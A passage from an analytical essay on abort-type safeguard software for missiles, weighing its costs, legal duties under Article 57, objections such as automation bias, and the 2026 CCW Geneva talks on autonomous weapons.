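Few people would quarrel with the first two steps. The third is more doubtful, because Galliott and Scholz discuss the cost of developing the software but not the cost of its mistakes. Suppose that the software adds $5,000 to each of 10,000 missiles, that a missile costs $1 million, and that every false abort wastes one. Using the error rates from the earlier example, in which 50 of the 10,000 strikes are wrongful, the costs are these:

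| Safeguard | Wrongful strikes stopped | Missiles wasted | Cost per wrongful strike stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the crew's, 5% false blocks | 45 | 498 | $12 million |
| Same camera as the crew, 5% false blocks | 20 | 498 | $27 million |
| Errors independent of the crew's, 0.5% false blocks | 45 | 50 | $2 million |

The software costs $50 million in every row, so false blocks account for about nine-tenths of the expense in the first two. Even so, $12 million is not obviously too much. The strike on the Kunduz hospital killed 42 people, so preventing it at that price would have cost less than $300,000 per life. American regulators routinely accept costs of more than $10 million per life saved for safer roads and aircraft. The moral argument therefore holds even for a fairly poor safeguard, as long as a false block wastes only a missile, but it does not extend to cases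 where a false block gets the crew killed.

The argument also applies to fewer cases than its examples suggest. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. A passenger train carries no protective emblem and displays no sign of surrender, so nothing on MinAI's list would have triggered an abort. The list would have to include ordinary civilian objects to cover this case.

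Galliott and Scholz cite as a precedent the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states banned small explosive bullets and promised to reach a further understanding whenever someone drafted a "precise proposition" about new weapons. They believe MinAI is such a proposition and could become a recommended standard for the legal review of weapons under Article 36. Companies that ignored the freely shared software would face moral pressure. However, they propose no error rate, whereas the mine protocol sets numerical limits.

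### Lewis's case for a wider safety net

Larry Lewis makes a broader argument in *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018). The report addresses the talks on autonomous weapons that states hold in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which the mine protocol belongs. Many delegates wanted a guarantee that a person would make the final decision to fire. Lewis replied with cases in which a person had made that decision and got it wrong.

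Lewis attributes about half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. Devitt and colleagues describe a broader category, human error, which also includes attacks on real targets where nobody noticed the civilians nearby.

One of Lewis's cases shows why he does not look for the remedy in the weapon alone. On 21 February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. Imagery analysts at another site told the crew that they had seen children. Nobody passed this on to the troops on the ground, who were deciding whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles after they had moved about 12 kilometres away from the troops. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

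A camera in one of the missiles would have shown three vehicles, with the children inside and no emblem to detect. A much simpler safeguard might have worked. If the analysts had typed "children" into a shared system, software could have held the strike until the ground commander acknowledged the message.

Lewis also finds several missed chances to save the American F/A-18 that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. Planners had not set up safe corridors for returning jets. A radar aircraft had reported the F/A-18 and its companion as friendly, but nobody connected that report with Patriot's own track. Lewis writes that the operator then ordered the firing units into "operate" mode and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. This sequence supports Scharre's account of the mode confusion.

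He therefore wants a "safety net" that covers the whole targeting process, and wants the Geneva talks to concentrate on reducing mistaken attacks instead of prescribing who fires the weapon. He cites an early study of self-driving cars to show that obeying rules is not enough. The cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They had covered little more than a million miles, so the rate was uncertain. A badly written safeguard rule could fail in the same way, since a state could comply fully by fitting every missile with a red-cross detector and still protect hardly anybody.

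Lewis's evidence supports a duty to improve targeting more strongly than a duty to fit any particular device. The reforms in Afghanistan were mostly changes in planning. For example, commanders placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery and bombs less often.

### The American submission of 2018

The United States made a related case to the Geneva talks in March 2018, in a working paper called *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems*. It described five ways in which such technology could reduce harm to civilians:

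- munitions that destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves;
- software that makes commanders more aware of civilians;
- better estimates of an attack's likely effects;
- automatic identification, selection and engagement of targets;
- less need for immediate fire in self-defence.

Of these, only self-destruction and the related mechanisms are safeguards in the full sense. Automatic target selection goes well beyond a safeguard. The United States argued that a weapon able to home precisely on a tank may hit fewer bystanders than an unguided shell. That is often true, but it is a different claim from saying that a machine that can only hold fire makes an attack safer.

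A safeguard that wrongly blocks a shot in self-defence does less harm on an uncrewed vehicle than on a crewed one. An uncrewed vehicle can wait until it is clear whether an approaching car is hostile, because the worst outcome is the loss of the vehicle. A rule could therefore reasonably require uncrewed vehicles to hold fire in more situations.

Washington was not proposing a duty. It wanted states to encourage these innovations instead of stigmatising or banning the technology.

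### What the duty to take feasible precautions requires

Article 57 already requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so perhaps a safeguard becomes compulsory as soon as it exists, depending on who has to act.

Article 57 applies to the people who plan or decide on an attack. It imposes nothing on the manufacturer and does not clearly oblige a defence ministry to buy better weapons. Precision-guided bombs raised the same issue decades ago. Military lawyers usually hold that states need not buy them, but that a commander who has them may have to use them when doing so is feasible and would spare civilians.

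Suppose a commander has 200 missiles with a reliable abort function and 2,000 without. He should probably use the 200 near towns, but he could save some for later attacks, because what is feasible depends partly on military needs. If a crew's missile has the function and nothing prevents its use, the crew would need a good reason to switch it off. A record of frequent false aborts might be one.

Commanders whose government buys no safeguards can argue that nothing better was available, while those who have safeguards have more to answer for. This gives governments an incentive not to buy them, which a treaty requirement could remove. Article 36 reviews will not remove it by themselves, because reviewers ask whether the law would forbid using the weapon, not whether somebody could have built a safer one.

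The other legal uncertainty is when the duty to verify a target ends. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and picking out the individual person or object. He argues that the duty applies to the specific person or object attacked. If a commander sends a weapon to find any enemy vehicle of a certain type, nobody knows at launch which vehicle it will hit, so the commander cannot have finished verifying the target by then. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the stricter view that the operator must complete verification before activating the weapon.

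If Sari is right, part of the verification must happen after launch, and a check inside the weapon is one way to do this. The legal case for an onboard safeguard is therefore strongest for weapons that find their own targets. When a person has chosen a specific target, such as a particular truck, Sari agrees that the person must verify it before launch. The safeguard is then an extra check, and it does not excuse a commander from the verification required before launch.

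During the flight, the remaining duty is to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. It would be a stretch to read this duty as requiring a state to install a camera that could reveal protected targets. But if the weapon already has the camera and the software, it is hard to see why its owner would be allowed to ignore a clear detection.

Lewis suggests that a duty could also arise if states compared rates of mistaken attacks and found that autonomous weapons made fewer, because using them might then count as a feasible precaution. The same kind of comparison could support a duty to use a safeguard, but the trial would have to be very large, and no government has published one.

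### Objections to a duty

Commanders may leave the checking to the machine. Experiments on automation bias make this plausible, and Lewis adds evidence that a safer weapon can end up in a less safe system. Armed drones had sharp cameras and small warheads, yet a study of Afghanistan found that they caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. Lewis attributes this partly to complicated chains of command and information that did not reach the people who needed it. He also thinks that forces trusted the drones' reputation for precision and so used inadequate targeting procedures. He notes that the finding applies to that period and setting.

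Galliott and Scholz warn that operators who depend on a machine for difficult decisions may lose their own moral skill. Their warning concerns more ambitious machines, but a crew that depends on MinAI to find ambulances could also lose the habit of looking for them. A rule could state that a safeguard's silence never counts as verification. That would address the legal excuse for not checking, but it would not keep a tired operator attentive.

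Soldiers also object that a machine could get them killed by refusing a lawful order. Lewis asks whether self-defence deserves separate treatment. Exempting it could meet the soldiers' objection, but it would also permit many attacks like those in his own cases. In Kunar in 2011, the commander who approved the attack on the girls cutting grass did so in self-defence, after a week of daily attacks on his soldiers. The Uruzgan vehicles also seemed to be an immediate threat. In 2002, an American gunship whose crew had observed ground fire attacked what turned out to be a wedding party.

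A better exemption would depend on the time available. When a missile is seconds from a ship, the crew has no time to deal with a safeguard's objection. The troops in Uruzgan had hours, and a soft block that required one more look would have added little to their risk. Cases like Kunar, where soldiers believe an attack is imminent but nobody is shooting yet, fall in between. For those, a warning that the crew can override with a second pull of the trigger seems a fair compromise.

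Some opponents fear that safeguards will make wider autonomy respectable, and the political record gives them some reason to. The American submission made a single humanitarian case for self-destructing munitions and automatic target selection. Russia still argues this way. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages for humanitarian law and that new restrictions are unnecessary.

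A state can, without contradiction, require an abort function on missiles that people aim and ban missiles that find and attack people on their own. But spending on the abort function also pays for technology that autonomous missiles use. A company that has fitted a missile with a camera and recognition software that can change its course has built much of what an autonomous missile needs.

This raises the worry that the same recognition software could select targets. How serious the worry is depends on what the software recognises. A red-cross detector is a poor tool for finding enemy soldiers, although a force that wanted to destroy hospitals could use it to find them. A surrender detector is closer to a targeting tool because it must first find people and track their hand movements. Hinck and colleagues suggest software that recognises combatants and spares everybody else, but changing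 one line of code would turn this into an autonomous weapon.

Armies are developing target recognition anyway, so an emblem detector adds little danger. A combatant detector adds more danger, especially if its makers publish the code and training data, as Galliott and Scholz recommend. States could share emblem images freely and be more careful with software that classifies people.

Finally, a safeguard may blur responsibility. If it fails to block a strike it should have blocked, the crew can point to the software, its maker to the training data, and the ministry to the tests. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, insists that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and its statement to the Geneva talks added that chains of command must always be human (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). That principle is fairly easy to apply to a weapon under human command, because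 somebody ordered the strike and had a duty to verify the target, whatever the software did.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a safeguard wrongly blocks a shot. If a hard block stops a crew from shooting down a drone and the drone kills them, nobody on the scene decided to hold fire. The people who required the block and set its threshold should answer for the deaths, which is a reason to record who they were.

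Lewis points out that only intentional acts and serious negligence count as war crimes, so an honest mistake does not. A log showing that a gunner overrode a warning about an ambulance could make his mistake look reckless. That risk may make crews more careful, but it may also lead them to obey every warning, even false ones, or give armies a reason to prefer weapons that keep no log.

### What the ICRC and the campaigners want

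Galliott and Scholz presented MinAI partly as an answer to Stop Killer Robots, which they believed wanted a complete ban on AI in weapons. The coalition's current demands are narrower. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous systems. These demands do not cover a bomb that a person aims and software can call off.

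Stop Killer Robots does not appear to have taken a position on safeguards that can only restrain a weapon, but two of its arguments apply to them. In March 2026, the coalition told the Geneva talks that developers can reduce bias in recognition software but cannot eliminate it, and that groups already facing discrimination would suffer most. It was referring to weapons that would attack the wrong people, but a safeguard trained mostly on pictures of one population could also fail to recognise civilians from another, and so protect them less. The coalition also called automation bias a threat to meaningful human control and welcomed a draft paragraph on preventing it.

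Human Rights Watch helped found the coalition and seeks similar prohibitions. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, written with a Harvard law clinic, it examined Arkin's ethical governor and doubted that such a device could make fully autonomous weapons lawful. That criticism concerns a veto inside a machine that picks its own targets, where the veto has to make up for the lack of human judgement. It has less force when a person makes that judgement before the veto applies.

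The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has recommended effective human supervision, so that people can intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. This is the closest it comes to recommending such a safeguard, but it mainly means that a person can stop the weapon.

Sari also attributes to the ICRC the position that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine. MinAI labels objects as protected and acts on those labels, but it takes over no part of the legal assessment if a person has already completed all of it, as the ICRC demands. The ICRC's strict view of verification is therefore largely compatible with MinAI as an added safeguard, though it would be hard to reconcile with a commander launching first and relying on MinAI to check the target.

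### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The states in the CCW held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. A group of governmental experts had already met formally for 30 days over three years to work on the elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

According to the United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the agreed elements for the preparatory meeting. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that humanitarian law applies, and require human judgement and control. They also cover responsibility and list measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The experts did not decide whether any of these elements should become binding.

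In the June 2026 version that Sari quotes, the elements concern systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by their human operator. A tank gun, or a missile aimed at a chosen truck, would therefore fall outside them, whether or not it had a safeguard.

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' earlier draft of 18 December, did include a clause on timely deactivation and on self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The experts had agreed to the draft only provisionally, with nothing settled until everything was. In den Bosch's summary does not mention the clause. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before adoption.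 It is therefore uncertain whether the adopted text includes the clause.

If it did, it would require much less than MinAI. The functions it names respond to a clock, a dying battery or a person's command, and none requires the weapon to recognise an ambulance. A self-destruct timer limits how long a weapon can search, but it will not stop the weapon from attacking a hospital before the time runs out.

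Other provisions may matter more. In August, ICRC (2026) highlighted a draft prohibition on using autonomous weapons when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. A state might rely on safeguards to show that it can limit those effects, and would then need evidence that the safeguards work. The draft also included a call for predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation, which a safeguard built on a neural network might itself have difficulty achieving.

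Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. So for now, even a clause on self-destruction would be at most a political commitment.

The Review Conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

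Support for a treaty is broad, but the counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries at the conference supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one objection would have been enough to block it.

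A clause requiring self-destruction or deactivation may have a better chance of being adopted than most. The United States included such mechanisms among the humanitarian benefits it described in 2018. In 2025 it resisted a general standard of human control and asked for specific measures instead, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The CCW's mine protocol contains numerical requirements that negotiators could use as a model. A similar clause on recognising hospitals or surrender would need maximum rates for missed blocks and false blocks, and no government has yet published test results on which to base them.
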